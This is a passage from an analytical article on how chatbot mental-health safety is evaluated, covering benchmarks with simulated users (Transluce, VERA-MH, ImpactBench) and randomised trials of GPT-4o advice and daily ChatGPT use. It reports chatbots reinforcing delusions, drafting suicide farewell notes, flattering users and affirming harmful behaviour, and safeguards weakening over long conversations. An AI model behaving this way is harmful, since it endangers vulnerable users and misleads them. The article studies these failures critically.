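The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,215 conversations, the limit is 3/1,215, or about 0.25%. The limit is higher for any single part of the benchmark. If the 19 languages have equal shares, each has about 64 conversations, and finding no failures in one language rules out only failure rates above about 4.7%.

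A failure rate of 0.25% would apply only to conversations about dangerous subjects, which most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users never raise. But about 1.5 million of them may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each has one such conversation a week, that rate would mean about 3,700 dangerous replies a week to people at risk of suicide. To be confident that the number was below 100, OpenAI would need about 45,000 test conversations about suicide without a single dangerous reply.

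The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble those of real users. Developers can easily generate more conversations, but repeating the same few questions adds little information. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked several models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. GPT-5 never directly answered any of the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous. Its successor, GPT-5.1, directly answered one of them 81 times out of 100, and the other five about once in 500 attempts. A test without that one question would have given GPT-5.1 a nearly clean record, even with thousands more repetitions of the other five.

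The same researchers examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. They found no user at risk of suicide who didn't receive crisis resources, but they found three cases in which a mention of self-harm without suicidal intent got no crisis response. The failure rate was 0.015% across all the conversations, most of which involved no such risk, and 0.38% among those that a model judge had flagged for possible suicide or self-harm.

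Both rates are far below most of Ash's failure rates on published sets of hard questions about suicide and self-harm, which ranged from 0.4% to about 11%. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor real use continuously instead of relying on a fixed benchmark. But part of the gap exists because the researchers ran the hard questions on Ash's language model alone, whereas real users were also protected by a separate system that detects risk and displays crisis resources. Any failures that the judge overlooked also went uncounted, because clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the risk-detection system had missed.

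### Testing at the speed of releases

The best argument for grading replies is that developers can do it before each release. OpenAI ran mental health tests with simulated users for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). It ran them again, alongside MentalHealthBench, for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026). An eight-week trial of Astra that started on 3 September would still have been running when the addendum came out.

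Developers can also give an old and a new model the same conversations, so any difference in the replies must come from the models or from chance. Transluce, an independent evaluator, explains its own use of simulated users by noting that real users never have the same conversation twice. Simulation also avoids exposing people in a crisis to bad replies. OpenAI used long test conversations to work on a known weakness, the tendency of safeguards to fail as a conversation goes on, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations.

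But a test can catch only the faults that somebody has thought to test for. When OpenAI released the August 2025 version of GPT-5, it did not yet have its tests for emotional reliance or for psychosis and mania. As a result, ChatGPT's default model for seven weeks was one that later failed 73% of the hard conversations about psychosis and mania. Evidence about users can help developers find missing tests, and OpenAI drew on real conversations and user research when it decided what to measure. Existing tests can then help keep known faults from returning. OpenAI said it would add both areas to its standard safety tests for future models, so it should notice before release if a new model scores as poorly as the August version.

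## Simulated users in crisis: Transluce's test of 77 model variants, 2026

A grader who sees only a chatbot's first reply to someone who mentions suicide won't see whether its later replies get worse. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

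The model generates each reply from everything written so far in the conversation, so a long history may eventually influence its replies more than its safety training does, even though the model doesn't change.

On the same day, the Associated Press reported that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him into taking his own life (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*). According to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*, other families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, and both companies deny the allegations.

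Users have also described delusions that developed while they were using ChatGPT, as in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reported on an analysis of real conversations in which chatbots often reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The analysis covered only delusional users, so it can't show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbots caused the delusions.

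### How Transluce ran its test

A year after OpenAI's statement, Transluce published a test that evaluates whole conversations. It used 157 simulated users, played by language models, with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Each simulated user exchanges messages with the chatbot, responding to its replies. Model judges then check the conversation for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach human support.

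Transluce generated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations contain just over a million messages, about 20 per conversation, and roughly half come from the chatbot. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each simulated user talked to each variant about four times.

More than 30 clinical experts, including some from the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped to define the 14 behaviours. According to Transluce, half of them have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. The test is a stronger candidate for a surrogate endpoint than a general quality rating, because some evidence already links the behaviours to outcomes for people. But much of that evidence probably comes from people helping other people, and the same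 words may have a different effect when they come from a machine that is available all night.

To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce needed to know how people write to chatbots about their mental health. According to Axios's *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce also had people label conversations to check the judges and the simulated users.

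This arrangement made Transluce dependent on companies whose models it was rating. Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with them, along with the transcripts and the judges' results, so other researchers can at least check the scoring.

### Fewer reinforced delusions, but help with farewell notes

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82%. Transluce also found almost no cases in which newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they referred users to human support much more often. Jordan News reported that the Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more often and referring users to other people less often.

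Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models. The range from 2 to 36% is wide enough that a person prone to delusions might have good reason to prefer one current model to another.

The remaining problems mostly arise when a user asks for help with a task. Recent models will still write fiction about suicide when details in the conversation suggest that the story is about the user, and they occasionally help write farewell notes to relatives. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" such distress.

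Models increasingly mix helpful and harmful content in the same reply, for instance by urging the user to seek support and then supplying the farewell note. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply the note without any such advice. But a grader who only checks for a hotline number would pass the reply.

Suicide-related fiction is hard to grade because writing it might relieve one person's distress but help another rehearse suicide. Transluce calls it a grey area. To resolve it, researchers would have to find out how people felt and what they did after writing such a story with a chatbot, rather than read transcripts more carefully.

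*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes less encouraging research, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. This doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce, which found that newer models referred users more often than older ones, but not always. The tests may also differ in how obvious they make the crisis or in what they count as a referral. The Hemingway Report, a newsletter on mental health, counts more than sixty evaluations of AI in this field and no shared standard, so a developer can easily find one on which its model does well.

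### The app and the developer interface

Most evaluators test models through an API, the interface programmers use to build a model into their own software, but most people use an app, where the developer may add instructions, filters or help messages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. The models were generally no safer in the app than through the API, apart from the app's banners with crisis resources.

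This supports using API tests to judge what current models write. It also means users can't count on the app to correct the model's faults.

Transluce could not make this comparison for the older models because their developers had removed them from the apps. The 69 to 82% range therefore comes from testing those models through the API, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time. The fall to between 2 and 36% is strong evidence that the models have improved, but weaker evidence of how much ordinary users' experience has changed.

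### VERA-MH

Transluce tested for several kinds of crisis. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) focuses on suicide risk. Most of the team work at Spring Health, a mental health company. They wrote 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The no-risk personas are controls, used to identify chatbots that treat every user as at risk. The researchers recommend two conversations per persona, of up to 30 turns each.

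A model judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, keeps a supportive tone and respects the limits of an AI. The most serious fault in each of these five dimensions determines the rating for that dimension, so a warm manner can't make up for failing to mention a crisis line.

Six Spring Health clinicians helped validate an earlier version, which had only ten personas. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot was involved. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 among the clinicians (Krippendorff's alpha) and 0.81 between the model judge and the clinicians' consensus. These results are good, and much better than those of the model judges in CounselBench, probably because the VERA-MH judge answers narrow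 questions one at a time.

The clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. High agreement between the judge and the clinicians doesn't solve this problem, since they could agree about a conversation that no suicidal person would have. Early versions of the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers shortened the messages and told the simulated users to leave if they no longer expected anything useful. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration.

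That change makes the test more realistic, but the test doesn't cover what happens after the conversation ends. A suicidal person who gives up on a chatbot may call a friend or may be left more hopeless.

### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, has a much broader aim. The team, led from the MIT Media Lab, describes its platform as an evaluation of "AI's impact on human outcomes" and wants to help developers anticipate effects on people before they occur. Each of the platform's 809 metrics pairs a behaviour with a judgement that it is beneficial or harmful. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, which works out at six per metric for each model, and used a model judge to score them.

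The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They were commonly strong in emotional support and weak in supporting users' own learning. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harmful behaviour and 15.9 points for being helpful.

These figures don't measure the chatbots' impact on people, because no humans used them. The researchers infer the impact from earlier research. For example, some studies suggest that people learn less when they rely on AI without guidance, so ImpactBench scores a model higher for guiding a student towards an answer and lower for doing the work for the student.

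This is a reasonable way to choose what to measure, and better than relying on raters' taste. But each metric then serves as a surrogate endpoint, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others. Even a well-supported metric could mislead, because a student who gets patient guidance from one chatbot may lose interest and ask another for the answer.

The team also checked its judge against experts. A majority of the experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and these two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases:

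(0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667

The judge can therefore usually tell whether a model showed a given behaviour.

### What longer conversations add

Conversations of several turns reveal faults that single replies can't. A user may mention suicide only in passing, after ten messages about work, and the chatbot has to notice. Belli and colleagues add that a reply that is safe on its own can become harmful if the chatbot repeats it. A user who has said three times that they can't face calling a hotline needs some other kind of help than being given the number again.

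*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Nature Medicine, 2026) found that risk built up over several turns rather than appearing abruptly. Its test, SIM-VAIL, used simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities and scored each turn separately. A chatbot might first sympathise with a user's suspicion of a neighbour, then accept it as fact, and later help plan a response, with each reply only slightly worse than the one before.

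Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its safeguards never weaken. If each reply independently has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, a conversation with 10 replies has about a 5% chance of containing a dangerous one. With 200 replies, the chance is about 63%. To show that safeguards weaken, researchers therefore have to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the same conversations, not just the share of short and long conversations that contain a dangerous reply.

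Transluce's conversations average 20 messages, about ten of them from the chatbot. That is long for this kind of research but short compared with the conversations that caused the concern. OpenAI's warning was about "many messages over a long period of time". A model could do well with all 157 simulated users and still fail someone who has talked to it every night for months.

OpenAI was working on ways to keep its safeguards consistent across conversations, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if a user mentioned suicide in one chat and later started another. VERA-MH can't test this because it starts every conversation afresh and judges each one separately.

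### What a simulated user cannot show

Longer conversations would help with some of these problems, but a simulated user would still have no symptoms that could improve or worsen. If the chatbot advises it to see a doctor, it may write that it has made an appointment, but only because its underlying language model predicts that a person might write this. It also won't grow attached to the chatbot and come back next month, or feel better and stay away.

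*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated patients whose thoughts and feelings change during therapy with an AI. A patient can become more hopeless after a dismissive reply, for example, so the researchers can look for harm that develops over time, which a patient with fixed traits would not reveal.

But the deterioration follows from the researchers' assumptions about how patients react. If they assume that validation always calms people, a chatbot that agrees with everything will appear to help. To check these assumptions, they would need to collect data on real patients over time, which the simulation is supposed to replace. The usage patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic shared with Transluce can't provide this check, because they describe how people write to a chatbot but don't show how those people were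 a month later.

Simulations are still a good way to find dangerous models. No research group could run trials of 77 variants, most of which would be obsolete before the results came in. A model that reinforces most of the delusions it encounters is a poor choice for anyone at risk of psychosis. But Transluce's figures don't measure how much users would benefit from a safer model. A fall from 80% to 10% in reinforced delusions might prevent many psychotic episodes, or hardly any if most people who become delusional would have done so anyway.

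### How often real users come to harm

To estimate that benefit, researchers would first need to know how often chatbots harm people now. In August 2026, Diel, Torous and colleagues published the broadest survey of the evidence, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, in npj Digital Medicine. They searched five databases and included 119 of the 3,137 articles they found.

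The review lists 22 types of harm and risk, from emotional dependence to the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that someone relies on. The list comes from 32 conceptual articles, such as editorials and theoretical papers, that did not measure users. Diel and colleagues counted how many articles mention each harm. Nine mention severe cases such as suicide risk and psychosis, while one mentions damage to a patient's relationship with a therapist. The counts reflect researchers' concerns, and a harm that nobody has written about could be more common than either of these.

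Many of the other 87 articles are empirical studies, but they also have gaps. Twenty-nine of the articles examine the use of chatbots for mental health support, often by rating chatbot replies to written cases against clinical standards. Another 36 concern dependence and link problematic use to mental health symptoms, but this correlation could arise because people who are already unwell use chatbots more. Only seven articles deal with psychosis.

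Diel and colleagues describe the press reports and lawsuits as "neither population-representative nor causal". The review does not establish how often chatbots show three of their best-known faults (false information, bias and flattery) or how these affect users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026).

Researchers who searched one hospital system's records found psychiatric patients whose symptoms had apparently worsened with chatbot use. But doctors there don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search found only patients who had happened to mention them. "We are only seeing the tip of the iceberg," one of the researchers, Østergaard, told PsyPost, a psychology news site. Nobody knows how many other patients were harmed, or how many used a chatbot without harm or with some benefit. Chung and colleagues (2026), who reviewed harms reported in the media, call for formal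 safety monitoring to find out whether the reports reflect a real clinical pattern.

Even a complete count of cases would need to be compared with the number expected without chatbots. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have strange conversations in their chat histories, because people who are becoming ill tend to talk about what preoccupies them. An extra 10,000 cases caused by chatbots would be a disaster, but they would raise the total by only 5%, and no collection of individual stories could reveal that increase.

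## One conversation and a follow-up weeks later: the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice

A randomised trial can reveal an increase in harm that individual cases would miss. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, with staff of the medical AI company Limbic AI. The researchers graded GPT-4o's replies and, two to three weeks later, asked the people who had read them how they were. Almost all the replies were safe by the researchers' standard, and most people said they had acted on the advice. At follow-up, the people given advice were no better off than those who had chatted with GPT-4o about their hobbies.

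### Eight kinds of adviser and a chat about hobbies

In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, symptoms, sleep and well-being. Each then chose a topic, either health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or found it hard to trust friends. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

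In eight of the groups, 2,046 people in all, participants discussed a personal problem. The groups differed in the instructions that GPT-4o received, which varied in three ways, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- **Safety.** Half the groups got a chatbot with a long list of rules, such as checking whether advice might be unsuitable for the person and referring them to an expert where necessary. The others got one with little more than an instruction to keep the user safe.
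- **Actionability.** The chatbot either had to make any advice specific and practical or could give any kind of advice, as a good friend would.
- **Personal information.** The chatbot either did or did not receive the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

The remaining 256 people, the control group, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. They received the same payment and filled in the same questionnaires. Everyone in the trial used GPT-4o, so it can't show whether 20 minutes with the chatbot is better or worse than 20 minutes without it.

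### How the researchers graded the replies

People were going to read this advice, so the researchers needed an automated judge to check each reply before it appeared. Professionals including doctors, therapists and life coaches helped write guides for grading advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers had GPT-4 generate about 6,700 examples across the range of harm. Experts graded them, and the researchers used 6,274 to train and test a small version of Meta's Llama model. On examples it had not seen, this judge correctly separated safe advice from harmful advice 96% of the time. The same model scored 77% without the training, and GPT-4o scored 93%.

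The 96% applies to fairly clear cases. Before the researchers cleaned up the data, the experts' agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance) was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health. The researchers disregarded the graders who agreed least with the others, dropped the examples that divided the rest, and left the middle level of harm out of the two-way test. The judge should therefore be good at catching advice that most experts would condemn, but it is less informative about replies that would divide them, which seem to be common in mental health.

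When the judge flagged a reply, GPT-4o wrote a new one and the participant never saw the first. After the trial, the researchers read the flagged replies themselves and concluded that 0.09% of all of GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these replies.

The manual check was important because, with harmful replies this rare, most of the judge's flags could have been false alarms. But it could not find harmful replies that the judge had missed, so the true rate may be higher than 0.09%.

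The long list of safety rules did not detectably reduce the number of harmful replies. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that such instructions have limited impact, but the trial was too small to establish this. Only 22 participants across the nine groups were affected, about two or three per group, so the trial could easily have missed an effect even if the rules had halved the risk. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a statistical model with or without differences between the groups fitted the counts better.

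### Three quarters said they followed the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. GPT-4o also gave advice in the control group's chats about hobbies, about 0.4 pieces per exchange.

The 16-point gap is more informative than the 75.6% because participants reported their own behaviour. Some people will say they followed advice out of politeness or because they misremember, which should inflate the rates on both sides of the comparison. But the gap is imperfect too, because GPT-4o made more suggestions in the advice groups, and people who hear more suggestions are more likely to follow at least one.

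More than 60% of participants followed advice even when its stakes were high. To measure the stakes, AI models scored the most important piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. The researchers found no reliable link between the stakes and the rate at which people followed the advice. Among people who called their own problem very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

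These figures probably overstate how many people made a large change in their lives. Someone GPT-4o advised to change career might have only updated their CV by the follow-up two weeks later and reasonably reported following the advice. Still, a majority reported acting on advice about serious matters after a single conversation, even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution.

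Only one of the three variations in GPT-4o's instructions affected whether participants followed its advice. When GPT-4o had personal information about them, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, or advice from a chatbot that flattered them or sought their approval, but these are only correlations. Their ratings of how safe the advice was did not predict whether they followed it.

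A flattering reply can do damage without containing anything a harm judge would flag. Stanford (2026) summarised an experiment by its computer scientists, published in *Science*, in which chatbots affirmed users' behaviour in personal matters even when it was harmful or illegal. Users came away more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, and they preferred the agreeable chatbot. For example, a reply that takes a user's side in a quarrel with their sister may suggest nothing dangerous, but the user may then not apologise to her.

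### Well-being after the conversation and at follow-up

The researchers combined the answers to 90 questions into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.15. In the abstract, the researchers call this a temporary reduction in well-being, but in the discussion they describe conversations with the chatbot as giving a temporary boost, so the advice groups may have had a smaller boost. Either would be unsurprising, since most people find 20 minutes talking about a hobby more pleasant than 20 minutes talking about problems in their marriage.

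Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better than the control group. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect in either direction. That makes it much more useful than a small study that finds no difference.

The trial could have missed a narrow benefit. The score covers everything from sleep to job satisfaction and is very stable, with a correlation of at least 0.89 between any two measurements. If someone slept better thanks to GPT-4o's advice but still disliked their job, their score would barely change. The questionnaires also asked how people felt, but not whether they had put off seeing a doctor because a chatbot had already advised them.

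People who followed GPT-4o's advice reported larger gains than people who didn't, whether or not the advice was about a personal problem. In the advice groups, well-being at follow-up had improved by 0.11 more among those who followed the advice. They also agreed more strongly that it had made them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale. In the control group, the difference in well-being was 0.17, and the difference in agreement was again about one point. Without the control group, the results would have looked like a success for GPT-4o.

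One explanation is that people with more energy or optimism are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better a few weeks later. Another is that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Following advice may also help regardless of its subject, since joining a choir may improve someone's mood as much as having a difficult talk with their manager.

The overall null result doesn't exclude that last possibility. Only about 16 more people in every 100 followed advice in the advice groups than in the control group. If following it really raised well-being by 0.11, the group's average would rise by

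0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.018

which is well inside the interval. To find out whether following the advice helps, researchers could randomly assign some participants to get reminders about it, and then compare the well-being of people who did and didn't get them.

### Who got worse

An average can hide harm to a minority, so the researchers also counted participants whose symptoms worsened on the PHQ-2 for depression or the GAD-2 for anxiety, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted everyone whose score rose from below 3 to 3 or above, the usual threshold for possible illness, and everyone whose score rose by at least 2 points, which they treated as reliable deterioration. About 6 to 8% of participants in every group, including the control group, got worse on these measures.

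That is roughly 150 people on each measure. People who had talked about their hobbies deteriorated at about the same rate. Without that comparison, a report that 150 people became more depressed within three weeks of asking a chatbot for advice would be alarming. Most of these cases were probably ordinary fluctuation, because the scale is so short that someone's score can rise two points if they choose the next answer up on both questions.

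The comparison is less precise for these counts than for the average score. With about 250 people in the control group and a rate near 7%, the margin of error on the difference is more than 3 percentage points. The invented chatbot B, which harmed one extra user in every 33, could have gone undetected in a trial of this size. In addition, 112 people did not complete the follow-up, and nobody knows how they were doing. They were spread evenly across the groups, so they are unlikely to have distorted the comparison much, but there were nearly as many of them as there were people who deteriorated.

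The participants also differed from the users who people worry about most. They came from the general population and discussed a problem because the study paid them to. They most often discussed physical illness, work and relationships, and mental health conditions were a separate, less common topic. GPT-4o looked nearly harmless with these people, yet it reinforced delusions or mania in more than two thirds of Transluce's simulated conversations. These results are compatible because hardly anyone in a general sample is likely to bring up a delusion in a 20-minute chat. Trials with patients would be needed to find out how such advice affects people who are already mentally ill.

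### A larger version with three models

The researchers have since expanded the trial. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an article on a Japanese personal website, describes a fourth version of the paper, dated 26 August 2026, which adds Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. 山下's ITmedia news report, *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026), also puts the sample at about 6,000 and the share who followed the AI's advice at around 80%.

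| | November 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed personal advice | 75.6% | 75–79% |
| Followed advice in the hobby chat | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Potentially harmful replies before filtering | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| Participants who would have met one | 22 (0.96%) | 73 (1.13%) |
| Lasting gain over the hobby chat | None found | None found |

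The main findings held for all three models, so they don't seem to be specific to GPT-4o. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, well-being rose briefly after both kinds of conversation and then returned to its earlier level. This supports the reading that advice gave people a smaller boost and did not lower their well-being. People followed advice slightly less often when the problem was more serious, but still did so 64% of the time when it was very severe.

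The share of harmful replies rose almost fourfold between the versions, while the share of participants who would have received one rose by less than a fifth. If the conversations were about equally long, each affected person in the larger sample would have received about three times as many harmful replies as each one in the first, which would mean that harmful replies cluster in a few conversations. But the 0.33% may include flagged replies that nobody checked by hand, in which case the two percentages aren't comparable.

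### From one session to fifty

A 0.96% risk sounds low, but it applies to a single conversation. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of 2,028 people in the UK found that 8% used AI for emotional purposes weekly and 4% daily. Fifty sessions would take about a year at the weekly rate and seven weeks at the daily rate. If every session carried an independent 0.96% chance of at least one potentially harmful reply, the chance of meeting one within 50 sessions would be

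1 − (1 − 0.0096)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.38

or 38%. Because the estimate rests on only 22 people, anything from about 26% to 52% would be consistent with the data. The 1.13% from the larger version gives 43%.

The sessions are unlikely to be independent, however. People return to the same problems, and some problems draw bad replies more often than others. Suppose one user in ten has a 9.6% chance of a harmful reply in each session, and the other nine have no chance. The average risk per session is still 0.96%, but after 50 sessions only about 10% of users would have received a harmful reply, instead of 38%.

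The lower figure isn't reassuring, because 100 users would have about 48 sessions with a harmful reply in either case. These would be spread across 38 people if sessions were independent, most with only one each, but in the clustered case ten people would have nearly five each. Those ten might well be the people whose problems are the most dangerous to get wrong.

The first version of the trial offers some evidence that flags cluster in certain conversations. The researchers chose their statistical model because more conversations had no flags than they would expect if flags fell at random. They found no link between harmful replies and the severity of the problem, but 22 cases are too few to rule one out. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the risk could also grow from session to session if users continue the same conversation.

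### From a flagged reply to a harmed person

These percentages don't measure harm, because a flagged reply hurts someone only if they believe it, act on it, and the action turns out badly. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that AI advisers changed people's minds about everyday moral dilemmas as much as human advisers did, even though people considered the humans more trustworthy. When the researchers varied the quality of the justifications, people accepted little of the badly justified advice. This protects users from obviously poor advice, but harmful advice can be well argued.

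The UK trial can't show how often a harmful reply leads to harm, because its judge filtered out all such replies before participants saw them. That was the right decision ethically, but it meant the trial could not compare the outcomes of people who got better and worse replies, which researchers would need to do to test response ratings as a surrogate endpoint.

Even with the filter off, if all 22 people had seen a harmful reply and deteriorated as a result, the overall rate of deterioration would have risen by only about one percentage point, too little to stand out. For rare and serious failures, grading replies was therefore more sensitive than following up users, even in a trial with more than 2,000 people. But the grades did not show that three quarters of people would act on the advice, or that it would have no more lasting benefit than a chat about hobbies.

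A single session also can't show how a person's response to the chatbot changes with use. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Two groups had a personalised chatbot, and the third had one that had no memory of previous days. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, revealed more about themselves and became more willing to take its advice.

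The increases were small, and all the participants used a chatbot, so Akbulut and colleagues can't rule out that people would have given warmer answers by the fifth day of any pleasant study. But closeness grew about as fast with the chatbot that had no memory of earlier conversations as with the personalised ones. Even if a chatbot starts afresh every day, with the same small chance of giving a harmful reply, its user can still grow closer to it and may be more willing to follow that reply on the fifth day than on the first.

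The participants also rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, and those ratings stayed flat over the five days. But people in two of the three groups, including the one without personalisation, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Anyone tracking only the quality of the replies would have missed this change. Five days is too short to tell whether it lasts or whether people stop asking.

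## Four weeks of assigned chatbot use: the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies, 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, which asked people directly about emotional dependence and time with others. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds an analysis of how people use ChatGPT when they haven't been assigned to. OpenAI staff co-wrote both papers.

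### Three modes and three kinds of conversation

Each participant got a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice with a distant, professional manner, or an engaging voice with a livelier personality. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people got a daily personal prompt, such as asking for help to reflect on a treasured memory. Others got a daily non-personal prompt, such as asking how to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each.

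The main outcomes were four questionnaire scores:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1–4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with other people | LSNS-6 | 0–5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1–5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1–5 | End of week 1 |

Problematic use means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. The researchers first measured problematic use and emotional dependence after a week, so the starting level includes any dependence that developed during that week.

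The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but only 39% completed the study, whereas the UK trial of GPT-4o's advice kept about 95% of its participants. The nine groups ended up about the same size (the smallest had 99 people), so dropout seems to have been similar across conditions. But people who found a daily chat with ChatGPT upsetting may have dropped out of every group.

### What the assignment changed

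By the end of the four weeks, participants were on average less lonely but socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same criticism.

Two smaller experiments did have such a comparison. In the companion chatbot study, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people per group, though, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

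In the other experiment, in 2024, researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. Dependence did not measurably rise in either group. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the participants and found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or problematic use (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026).

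The OpenAI and MIT trial can show whether different modes or kinds of conversation had different effects. In the March 2025 version of the paper, both voice modes were associated with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those who talked about anything they liked. These results are adjusted for how long each person used ChatGPT, and the differences mostly faded or reversed among heavy users.

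That adjustment undermines the random assignment, because the mode may affect how long people talk. Suppose many kinds of people chat with the engaging voice for half an hour, but only very lonely people type for that long. Among half-hour users, the text group would then look lonelier even if neither mode affected loneliness. Something like this may have happened, since the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest-using tenth of participants. Fang and colleagues later revised their abstract, which now reports no effects of mode or conversation type.

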